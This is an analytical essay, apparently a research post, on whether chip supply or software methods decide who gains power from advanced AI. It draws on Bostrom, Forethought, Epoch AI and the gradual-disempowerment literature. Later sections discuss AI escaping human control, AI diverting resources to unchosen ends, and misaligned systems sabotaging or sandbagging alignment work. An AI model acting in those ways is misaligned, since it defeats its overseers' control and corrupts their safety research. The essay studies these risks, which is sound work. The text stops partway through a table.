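Developers already train their best models with about as much compute as they can afford, which seems to leave little overhang for a newcomer. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) found that leading laboratories were worried they had bought too little compute. Newman reports that the price of renting four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply after falling.

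Whether this removes the overhang depends on what "overhang" means. *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it, and suggests that the best candidate for a standard meaning is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term to mean that there is enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time the software exists. A developer that has put all its chips into one training run can't scale that run up, but it may still be able to run an enormous number of copies of the resulting model.

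In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the chips used to train an AI are free to run copies of it once training ends. It adds that even an AI that took up much of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs efficient enough to run a thousand successors. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies at once.

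A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 1.7 million tokens a second. After training, it could produce about 5.2 million a second, enough to run about 520,000 copies at ten tokens a second each, which is faster than most people speak. The real number might be several times lower, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them.

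If this is right, even a hardware-limited arrival could be abrupt. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first system would use most of its owner's compute, but it may do so only during training. But this doesn't help a small group, because the copies would run on a cluster that a large organization already owned.

A newcomer would have to find chips outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was in use for other work, so a newcomer would have to outbid the current users, which would take either a lot of money or a method that needed very little compute.

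### The case for a method that needs very little compute

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that such a method exists and that nobody has found it yet. Byrnes's evidence is that the human brain's learning algorithm has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, yet people with essentially the same brain design went from farming to building rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple "core" that language models lack. He guesses that a human-level system built around this core would need about one gaming graphics chip, even to train from scratch.

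Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train advanced AI once they knew how, and governments would gain little from watching large data centres. Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on today's approach, puts the figure in the millions. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of research in three years, so a laboratory with thousands of staff would have much less of an advantage than in Bostrom's example with three secret ideas. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, as in the case of open research under a software limit.

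Byrnes suggests that such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, though he concedes that it is rare for a very profitable breakthrough to be possible for years before anyone makes it. His examples of such delays are wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. This supports Byrnes's point that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time, but it casts doubt on his expectation that humans would find the new method, with language models remaining research aids comparable to a search engine. If AI can help solve problems this hard, it might also find the missing method in AI. The researchers in Bostrom's model would then include AI systems, giving an advantage to whoever had the chips to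 run them.

The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm is possible, but weaker evidence that a few people could find it, because decades of work and billions of dollars have so far failed, as Byrnes acknowledges. An efficient algorithm would also help existing powers as soon as they learned it, and they could run it on millions of chips. A small group's chance of overtaking them would depend on getting far enough ahead before they learned it. Byrnes thinks this is possible because the last stage might take anywhere from almost no time to two years, and the first such AI could use its advantage to acquire more chips.

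### New laboratories that are betting on a new method

Investors are putting a lot of money into small companies that hope to find better methods. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of these "neolabs", which do research before they build products. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with much less data and compute. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and was reported in October to have raised another $1 billion. AMI Labs, led by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March. Flourish was reportedly seeking about $500 million for AI inspired by the brain.

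These laboratories have few staff but a lot of money. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company with no product and a $6 billion valuation, a description that matches Flapping Airplanes. If the company has 24 staff, its latest funding comes to about $42 million per person. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes Accelerated Understanding, a start-up by two researchers that has built a different type of model. The model can handle so much information that a single computer might not be enough to run it.

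The sums raised show what these companies can afford, not how much compute they have bought. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each H100, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 chips for a year. That is 38 times the number that Barnett's trend implies for a typical innovation in 2028, so a well-funded newcomer could test many ideas. But Newman puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars. A company with $1 billion might make an important discovery but be unable to build the best model with it, unless the discovery also makes training much cheaper.

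Existing powers also own part of these newcomers. Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026) lists Google among the investors in Mirendil, a laboratory whose chief executive used to co-lead a research team at Google DeepMind. Alphabet's investment arm GV has invested in Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia has invested in both start-ups. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology to other companies to make their AI cheaper, so its success could strengthen the firms that already have the most chips. One of its founders, Asher Spector, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, so the company is counting on hardware being scarce as well as on its new idea. Newman accepts that a start-up with a new approach might pass OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks it at least as likely that those two companies would adopt the approach themselves.

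## The case that whoever owns the most chips wins under either limit

If OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt a start-up's approach, having the idea first may matter less than having the chips to use it. If hardware is the limit, the developer with the most chips will probably be the first to have enough for advanced AI. If software is the limit, another developer may find the missing method, but the one with the most chips can run more copies of the resulting system. Once those copies can do AI research, that developer can also improve the system faster than anyone else.

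### Three ways AI could speed up its own development

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought considers who would gain from this. It describes three feedback loops, each with a built-in delay:

- **Software.** AI improves AI software, as in a software intelligence explosion. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker.
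- **Chip technology.** AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then train and run better AI. Factories have to adopt the new technology and print a new stock of chips, which takes many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine the raw materials. New factories take years.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI laboratories have direct access to their own work and can generate the training data they need. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on skills that specialists learn through apprenticeship. Chip production requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

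If the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software is strong enough, it can drive an intelligence explosion alone. If not, AI progress might still accelerate once AI also improves chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. Forethought predicts a different distribution of power in each case.

| What the explosion needs | Who controls it | Where it probably happens | How concentrated power is |
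|---|---|---|---|
| Better software only | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | The United States | Potentially very concentrated, perhaps in one country or company |
| Better software and better chips | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | The United States, with allies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | More distributed |
| Better software, better chips and more factories | Owners of chips and algorithms, the supply chain, and much of the industrial base, including mining, construction and energy | The United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

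China and the Gulf states appear in the last row because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive regulation. Forethought adds that authoritarian countries might maintain higher savings rates than democracies, which would help pay for the construction. So an explosion that spreads power across more countries could still leave most of their citizens with very little of it.

Much depends on how far software can improve without more hardware. Forethought thinks it about as likely as not that the software loop would accelerate, and very roughly estimates that software could become a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits. But it also finds a "bumpy" scenario plausible, in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down because further progress depends on hardware. Chip suppliers would then regain some leverage, and a rival six months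 behind might reach the same plateau six months later, unless the leader had used that time to stop the rival.

A larger software explosion could produce technology that shortens the delays in making chips. The winning laboratory might then need its suppliers less by the time hardware became the limit. Power is therefore most likely to be spread more widely, as in the lower rows of the table, if software progress stalls early, before one developer has a large enough lead to do without the others.

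### How this differs from Bostrom's account

Bostrom and Forethought both expect influence to spread more widely when hardware matters more. Bostrom expects this because anyone with enough money can buy chips, while Forethought expects it because the leader can't continue without the countries and companies that make them. A rich country that buys many chips but makes neither chips nor the machinery for them would therefore gain influence on Bostrom's reasoning but might gain little on Forethought's.

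Bostrom and Forethought differ more sharply about software. Bostrom imagined a hardware overhang in which one last algorithmic invention triggers an intelligence explosion, and the inventor could be a small group. Forethought focuses more on who can run the explosion fastest, and predicts it will be whoever has the largest stock of chips and starts with the best algorithms. This prediction identifies a winner if one laboratory has both, but not if the best algorithm belongs to a group with few chips, as in Bostrom's scenario.

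If the largest chip owner wins under either limit, whether openness helps or hurts existing powers no longer depends on which limit applies. Publishing every method would leave developers ranked by their chips, whether hardware or software had been scarce. This would help existing powers if they owned the chips, but the largest owner could be an AI company that hardly existed ten years earlier. A leader with both the most chips and the best secret methods would lose its advantage in methods, and the second-largest chip owner would probably benefit most.

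### Why better methods also help the largest owner

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so software progress might seem bound to make chips gradually less important. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The saving came from both cheaper computing and better algorithms.

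They distinguish two effects of such gains. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it requires less money. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, including for the largest developers.

Suppose three developers start with 1,000, 100 and 10 units of effective compute, and some important capability requires 3,000. None of them buys more chips, but shared methods become three times as efficient every year. The largest developer gets the capability after one year, the middle one after 3.1 years and the smallest after 5.2. By the time the middle developer gets it, the largest has 30,000 units. The largest developer stays ten times ahead of the next and is always the first to discover new capabilities.

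When Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions, most of the changes favour large developers. Leading companies have increased their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Large companies can also hire more researchers, keep the results secret and design their own chips. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues add that if AI becomes good at research, large developers could use more automated workers to improve their efficiency. This process is close to Forethought's software loop.

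Smaller developers benefit when a model's parameters are published or stolen, but the original developer still has a head start on the next model.

### How large a software lead makes up for fewer chips

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips needs methods ten times as efficient to match the rival's effective compute. If software efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*D* of its rival's chips must be ln *D* / ln *g* years ahead in its methods. For a tenfold deficit, that is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, and one year if it grows tenfold.

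Nobody knows *g* precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The table shows the required lead in years.

| Rival's advantage in chips | Efficiency doubles each year | Triples | Grows tenfold | Grows fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
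| 100 times | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Fast software progress therefore helps a small owner that is ahead, because each month of lead is worth more. But the lead has to consist of methods the rival doesn't have, so if most progress comes from published research, even a very large *g* might not help the small owner at all.

The required lead also grows if the rival keeps buying chips faster. If the rival's chip advantage doubles every year while efficiency triples, the smaller developer has to extend its lead by more than seven months each year to stay level.

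A tenfold compute deficit is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Forethought cites an estimate that the effective compute of leading models grows about tenfold a year, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. By Epoch AI's measure, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has been as wide as 14 months. The comparison is rough because other Chinese companies have more compute than those two, but it suggests that developers can make up part of a chip deficit through their own methods or by copying. Even so, no Chinese developer took the lead in the period Epoch AI covers.

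In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. Among smaller models, they found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A lead of that size would more than offset a tenfold deficit in compute. But they attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, and conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

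Both results have limitations. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute used to train many proprietary models, and they excluded models that reason at length before answering, which have since become very important. They also calculated compute from each model's own size and training data, so some of the apparent sixty-one-fold advantage may come from compute spent on other models and passed on through distillation.

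### What happens if the method leaks

Suppose the smaller developer has 100 chips and a secret method that makes them ten times as productive, while its rival has 1,000 chips and ordinary methods. Both have 1,000 units of effective compute. If the rival learns the method, it has 10,000 units, and the smaller developer is again behind by a factor of ten. Even a partial leak that made the rival's training three times as efficient would give it 3,000 units.

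If the method works better at larger scale, the smaller developer can end up further behind than it was before its discovery. Suppose the method multiplies the productivity of the smaller developer's 100 chips by 10 but that of its rival's 1,000 chips by 30. After the leak, the rival has the equivalent of 30,000 chips and the smaller developer has 1,000, so the gap has grown from tenfold to thirtyfold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

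A small owner with such a method has a strong reason to keep it secret, but may have trouble proving it works. Investors want evidence before they pay for chips, and rivals would learn from a convincing demonstration that there is a method to look for.

### Why drawing level may not be enough

Once AI does the research, two developers with equal effective compute may improve at different speeds. In the simple model of a software explosion, software efficiency *S* is proportional to *R<sup>r</sup>*, where *R* is cumulative research and *r* is the returns to software research. Suppose again that one developer has 1,000 chips and ordinary software, and the other has 100 chips and software ten times as efficient. Both can run the same number of automated researchers.

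If *r* is 2, however, the smaller developer's software has already taken about 3.2 times as much research as its rival's (the square root of 10). The smaller developer has used up more of the easy improvements, so its next doubling in efficiency also takes about 3.2 times as much research. With a workforce of the same size, it improves its software at about a third of its rival's speed.

A developer with *K* chips and software efficiency *S* improves at a rate proportional to *K* × *S*<sup>1 − 1/*r*</sup>. To match the pace of a rival with *D* times as many chips, it needs software *D*<sup>*r*/(*r* − 1)</sup> times as efficient as the rival's, provided that *r* is above 1. If the rival has ten times as many chips, the developer's software must be 100 times as efficient if *r* is 2, and a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, the central estimate that Forethought cites. Chips matter much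 more than software here because adding chips doesn't make the next discovery harder.

This seems to be one of the better arguments for the largest owner, but it depends on both developers working through the same sequence of ideas. A small group might find a new approach with plenty of easy improvements left, and its software could improve quickly despite being far ahead. It could also have started earlier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that a temporary lead could become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. That could apply to a small leader too, if its lead were long enough.

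The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, and including it would probably help whoever owns more chips. If software efficiency has a physical limit, developers that reach it will have equally efficient methods, so any remaining difference in effective compute will come from their chips.

### When a small owner could still win

A secret efficiency gain could be so large that a chip deficit hardly matters, as it would be with the undiscovered brain-like method in *Foom & Doom 1*. Forethought's three-month training delay might not apply either, because a system that needs only one gaming chip might also be quick to retrain. Ordinary progress is unlikely to produce a gain that large. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, offsetting a thousandfold chip deficit would take three years. The gain would therefore have to come from a single discovery unlike anything in the recent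 history of language models.

A small owner could also use other people's chips. A group with 1,000 chips and a tenfold better method could match an ordinary rival with 100,000 by renting another 9,000. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since renting turns money into compute, but it means that the largest *user* at the decisive moment may not be the largest owner. The arrangement is fragile because the chips' owner can refuse to renew the contract, and a government can order it to refuse. If an intelligence explosion takes only a few months, though, a one-year contract might be long enough. A group without the money to rent could steal computing time, but it would have to take thousands of chips' worth without the owners noticing.

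Extra compute may eventually add little. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for recognizing handwritten digits had passed 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute would gain almost nothing on that task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) extends this argument to language models. It compares a developer that spends $1,000 on each model with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Under the paper's main assumptions, the difference in how well their models predict text grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero.

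There is a limit to how well a model can predict human text, because it can't do better than perfect knowledge of what people write would allow. The three researchers are unsure whether their result holds for AI that learns by reinforcement or from data it generates itself. That is a serious limitation here, since advanced AI would presumably have to do more than imitate people.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the largest chip owner wins also depends on what people want from AI. They roughly estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, which implies that ten times as much compute lowers the error rate by about 30%. Suppose a small developer's model makes an error on 10% of steps, and a rival's model, trained with ten times as much compute, on 7%. Later, both error rates fall a hundredfold, to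 0.1% and 0.07%. The gap between them shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.03. But the longest task that each model completes half the time grows from about 7 steps to 690 for the small developer and from about 10 to 990 for the rival, so by this measure the gap widens from 3 steps to 300.

Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to catch up wherever performance has an upper bound that matters in practice. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat any human. If people keep getting value from longer or harder tasks, the largest developers may stay ahead indefinitely. Relative strength also matters in direct contests. A phone that beats every human at chess still loses to a stronger engine, and in trading or war a small advantage over an opponent may be worth a great deal.

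Even if there is a limit on how good each system can be, an owner with more chips can run more systems. If two countries have equally capable AI but one has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many automated engineers, analysts or hackers. A small owner does best at tasks where one success is enough and further copies add little, such as designing a weapon or finding a flaw in a critical computer system. This might allow a small state or group to deter a much larger one, or to do great harm, without giving it the workforce to run an economy or govern a country.

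## The case that neither limit decides who holds power

A country with far more automated engineers and analysts than its rivals still has to use them well. People who think neither chips nor methods will decide who holds power usually expect something to go wrong at this stage. A state may reorganize around AI too slowly, rely on it so heavily that it no longer needs its citizens, or lose control of it.

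### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used it poorly. The navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses such cases to consider who might gain from military AI.

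Horowitz's adoption capacity theory classifies military innovations by how expensive they are to adopt and how much they disrupt a military's organization. The expense depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology also has commercial uses, which help it spread. The disruption depends on how far a military has to rethink its main task and on whether the change threatens high-status people such as battleship admirals. High prices keep poorer states out, while major reorganization is hardest for old and successful militaries, which may believe they are ahead until it is too late. Combining the two factors gives roughly four cases.

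| | Little reorganization needed | Much reorganization needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Rich existing powers gain | Rich states that can reorganize gain, perhaps at the old leader's expense |
| Cheap | Many states adopt it, and nobody leads for long | Newcomers have their best chance |

Aircraft carriers were expensive, and using them required much reorganization. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to combine them in the fast attacks known as blitzkrieg.

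A hardware limit resembles a high financial cost. Horowitz expects that the more computing power useful military algorithms require, the fewer states will be able to create them. But this affects who can afford AI, not who can reorganize around it. Britain could afford aircraft carriers and still fell behind, so a hardware limit might keep poor states out without protecting the leading power from other rich ones. If software is the limit, AI becomes cheap once someone finds and shares the method, but newcomers gain much only if their larger rivals resist the changes needed to use it well.

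The American military has accepted some uses of AI more readily than others. Project Maven, which analyses drone video, was fairly easy to introduce because it threatened no important job. The Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was more hesitant about drones, and the Navy paid for a refuelling drone instead of an advanced armed one.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. In an interview with Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he says that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on how widely a country can spread new technology. He bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

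Simple arithmetic shows how much adoption could matter. Suppose that making a product takes a series of tasks, one after another. One country has AI that is 100 times as fast as a person but uses it only for tasks that took up 20% of the time. Another has AI that is five times as fast as a person and uses it for tasks that took up half the time. The first country's output rises by 25% and the second's by 67%. Even infinitely fast AI would barely help the first country further, because people would still be doing the other 80% at the old speed.

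In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They see such delays as a reason to ask how institutions could test drugs faster. If some countries reform more successfully than others, a country with slightly worse AI could benefit more from it than a country with better AI.

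### How a fast lead could make wide adoption unnecessary

These arguments depend on a rival having time to catch up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It illustrates this pace by speeding up the history of the past century tenfold. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. At that pace, if a military needed 20 years to learn carrier operations, technology would advance by the equivalent of two centuries in the meantime.

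The leader's own government would also be slow to change, but the leader might not need it to. An AI company that already organizes its work around its models could use them for research, cyberattacks or weapon design without waiting for hospitals and ministries to adopt them. The arithmetic above would also change if AI could do nearly every task itself. If very fast AI did the tasks that had taken up 95% of the time, output could rise almost twentyfold.

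Horowitz considered whether the first country to develop artificial general intelligence could lock in its leadership, but thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead. He was writing mainly about narrow systems, such as programs that recognize images. At the time, only half of surveyed AI researchers expected that AI could write a best-selling book by 2049. His historical cases are therefore weaker evidence about systems that could plan their own adoption.

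What a short lead in AI makes possible depends largely on how fast AI can improve its own software, which is disputed, and on what the leader wants to do. Forethought itself expects slower progress where research needs expensive or slow experiments. Disabling a rival's computers might take a few people and a data centre, but occupying its territory would take a great many machines. A short lead could therefore be enough to sabotage or blackmail a rival but not to govern it.

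### Why powerful institutions might stop needing people

Adoption could also go so far that it harms the people who depend on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary. Wages have equaled about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI replaced workers, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as consumers.

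States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they can refuse. Automated security forces would weaken this check, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass an AI tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax could pay for benefits, but it would also give the government another source of income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, so people might be comfortable and still have little influence.

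A hardware limit could either preserve or weaken citizens' power. If chips are scarce, firms will keep hiring people wherever AI costs more, so workers may keep their bargaining power for longer. However, a government can find, guard and tax large data centres, much as it can oil wells, and this could make it less dependent on its citizens. With a large hardware overhang, AI could replace workers much faster, but if it ran on cheap chips that many people owned, the income would be harder for a government to capture.

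### How citizens could lose while states gain

Citizens' loss of bargaining power does not by itself weaken a government, and may strengthen it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states could stop prioritizing citizens' interests, but asks why this would disempower the people in charge. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital, and governments could tax any income that went to AI. The dozens of people who control the leading countries and AI companies would also be few enough to coordinate. If their AI systems were reliable and truthful, these people would get plenty of warning before losing power.

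This distinction matters for Bostrom's argument because he counts ordinary people among the status quo powers. If citizens lost their influence to a few officials and owners, existing governments and companies would still be in charge, but power would no longer be distributed as it was before AI.

States themselves could also lose influence. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign off on policies while machine-run infrastructure determines which ones are feasible. AI lets a state do more but makes its leaders dependent on the systems and companies involved. If a finance ministry could collect taxes only with one company's model, the government would find it hard to punish that company, even if the government owned every chip the model ran on. To do so, it would need a second model or staff who could still do the work themselves.

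Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that competition could push everyone to hand over control, including leaders and owners. This might happen even if each person gained by it. Suppose one investor supervises AI closely and earns 5% a year. Another lets it run freely and earns 20%, but the AI diverts half of each year's growth to purposes nobody chose and reinvests it at 20%. After 20 years, the first investor has 2.7 times as much money as at the start and the second has 6.7 times as much. But the second investor controls only 18% of the total wealth grown from the original investment.

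*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would object that the example assumes AI that doesn't do what its owner wants. If people solved that problem, they could delegate nearly all their decisions and still get what they wanted. It grants that everyone could conceivably lose power anyway, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people. This argument seems right for a small group that can monitor its AI and make binding agreements. It is less reassuring if many countries and companies compete, because any of them could gain by breaking an agreement to keep humans in control.

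Some writers also question how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long shortage of chips could interrupt it and give voters time to respond. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. If states still need people to run them, citizens will keep some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. But it might not be much if the state needs only a few thousand specialists.

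### How everyone could lose control

If advanced AI systems escape human control, it will no longer matter much who bought the chips or discovered the method. The "control problem" is Bostrom's term for making AI do what its designers intend. One of his main concerns about openness is that it could make the race to build AI closer and leave less opportunity to solve this problem.

He gives the example of a developer that has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. If a rival is less than six months behind, the developer may lose its lead by waiting. More rivals make this worse. If each rival within six months of the leader independently has a 10% chance of being willing to launch without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three rivals, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty.

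Safety measures could also make a system less effective. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, as in another of Bostrom's examples, the safe AI's developer needs about a hundred times as much effective compute as its rival to keep up. A developer or coalition with that advantage could accept the slowdown until it found a better solution, but one in a close race couldn't.

A hardware limit makes it easier to work out which developers can wait. If a rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months. A leader that has just reached the level needed for advanced AI can therefore pause for six months without the rival reaching that level only if it has at least 3.2 times as much effective compute. Developers with similar budgets and the same published methods would be too close together to do this. A developer that owned most of the world's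 chips could wait, so the concentration of power that people fear for political reasons could make AI safer.

Under a software limit, the leader has to guess when someone else will have the same idea. If rivals would take two years on average to find it, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, a leader who pauses for six months has a 22% chance of losing the lead. If they would take only six months on average, the chance is 63%. Open research brings rivals closer to the idea, which shortens the time the leader can safely pause.

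The time available before the race's last stage also matters. A software limit could give safety researchers many extra years, but they might spend them studying the wrong kind of system. Once the method appeared, a hardware overhang would leave them little time to start again. Progress under a hardware limit would probably be easier to predict, since large data centres take time to build, and researchers could study weaker versions of the same system. Under either limit, openness might speed up AI development and so reduce the time available. Bostrom expected safety research to be relatively open anyway, so more openness would help it less than it helped other AI research.

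Bostrom doubts the reply that a world with many AI systems would be safer because the others could stop any one that misbehaved. Systems built from the same published design might all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs needn't favour people. He points out that competition among many modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a better reply: developers could set millions of AI systems to work on the control problem at more than 100 times human speed. If the systems were trustworthy enough to make some progress, they could help build more trustworthy successors. But badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work or make no real effort, and developers would need time to find out. So a lead long enough for a pause would still be valuable.

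### What would be left of the original claim

If adoption matters most, the bottleneck still affects who gets advanced AI, and Bostrom's claim about openness could be correct about access. But access alone wouldn't be enough to hold power. One rich state could still overtake another under a hardware limit, and a brilliant newcomer could fail to use its own invention.

If institutions stop needing people, a hardware limit could still protect the existing power of governments, large companies and wealthy owners, but not that of most citizens. If officials and owners also came to depend on systems they couldn't direct, whether hardware or software was the bottleneck would determine only who had power at the beginning.

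If people lose control of AI altogether, neither limit favours existing powers or newcomers. The bottleneck and openness would then matter mainly because they change the chance of losing control. Suppose a state expects 20% of the world's influence under closed research and 30% under open research, provided that humans stay in control. If openness raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 40%, the state can expect 18% either way. If openness raised that chance above 40%, the state would expect less influence under open research, even though it would have a larger share of whatever power humans kept.

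## What has driven AI progress so far: chips, algorithms or data

Whether hardware or software is the bottleneck may affect who gets advanced AI and how safely. Looking at what has improved AI so far gives some evidence about which it is, although an input can contribute a lot to progress without having been the limit. Researchers have estimated how quickly both inputs grew, but some recent experiments suggest that nobody can fully separate their contributions.

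### How fast compute has grown

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. The chip performance that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Together, these multiply to just over fivefold growth a year, most of it from higher spending. Some of that money paid for longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

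The world's stock of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate too.

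Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's total AI compute only if they take a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the total, and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. Within five years they have about 80% of it. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's, so hardware may soon become a tighter limit than it has been.

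### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers estimate the speed of software progress in two ways. One is to choose a test score, list the models that reached it, and see how fast the training compute they needed fell. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. From the scores of other GPT models, Anson Ho of Epoch AI worked out how much extra compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to the scores, compute and release dates of many models at once.

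Ho's 2026 survey compares four main studies of language models: Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025), a second study by Ho and colleagues (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Study | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Both |
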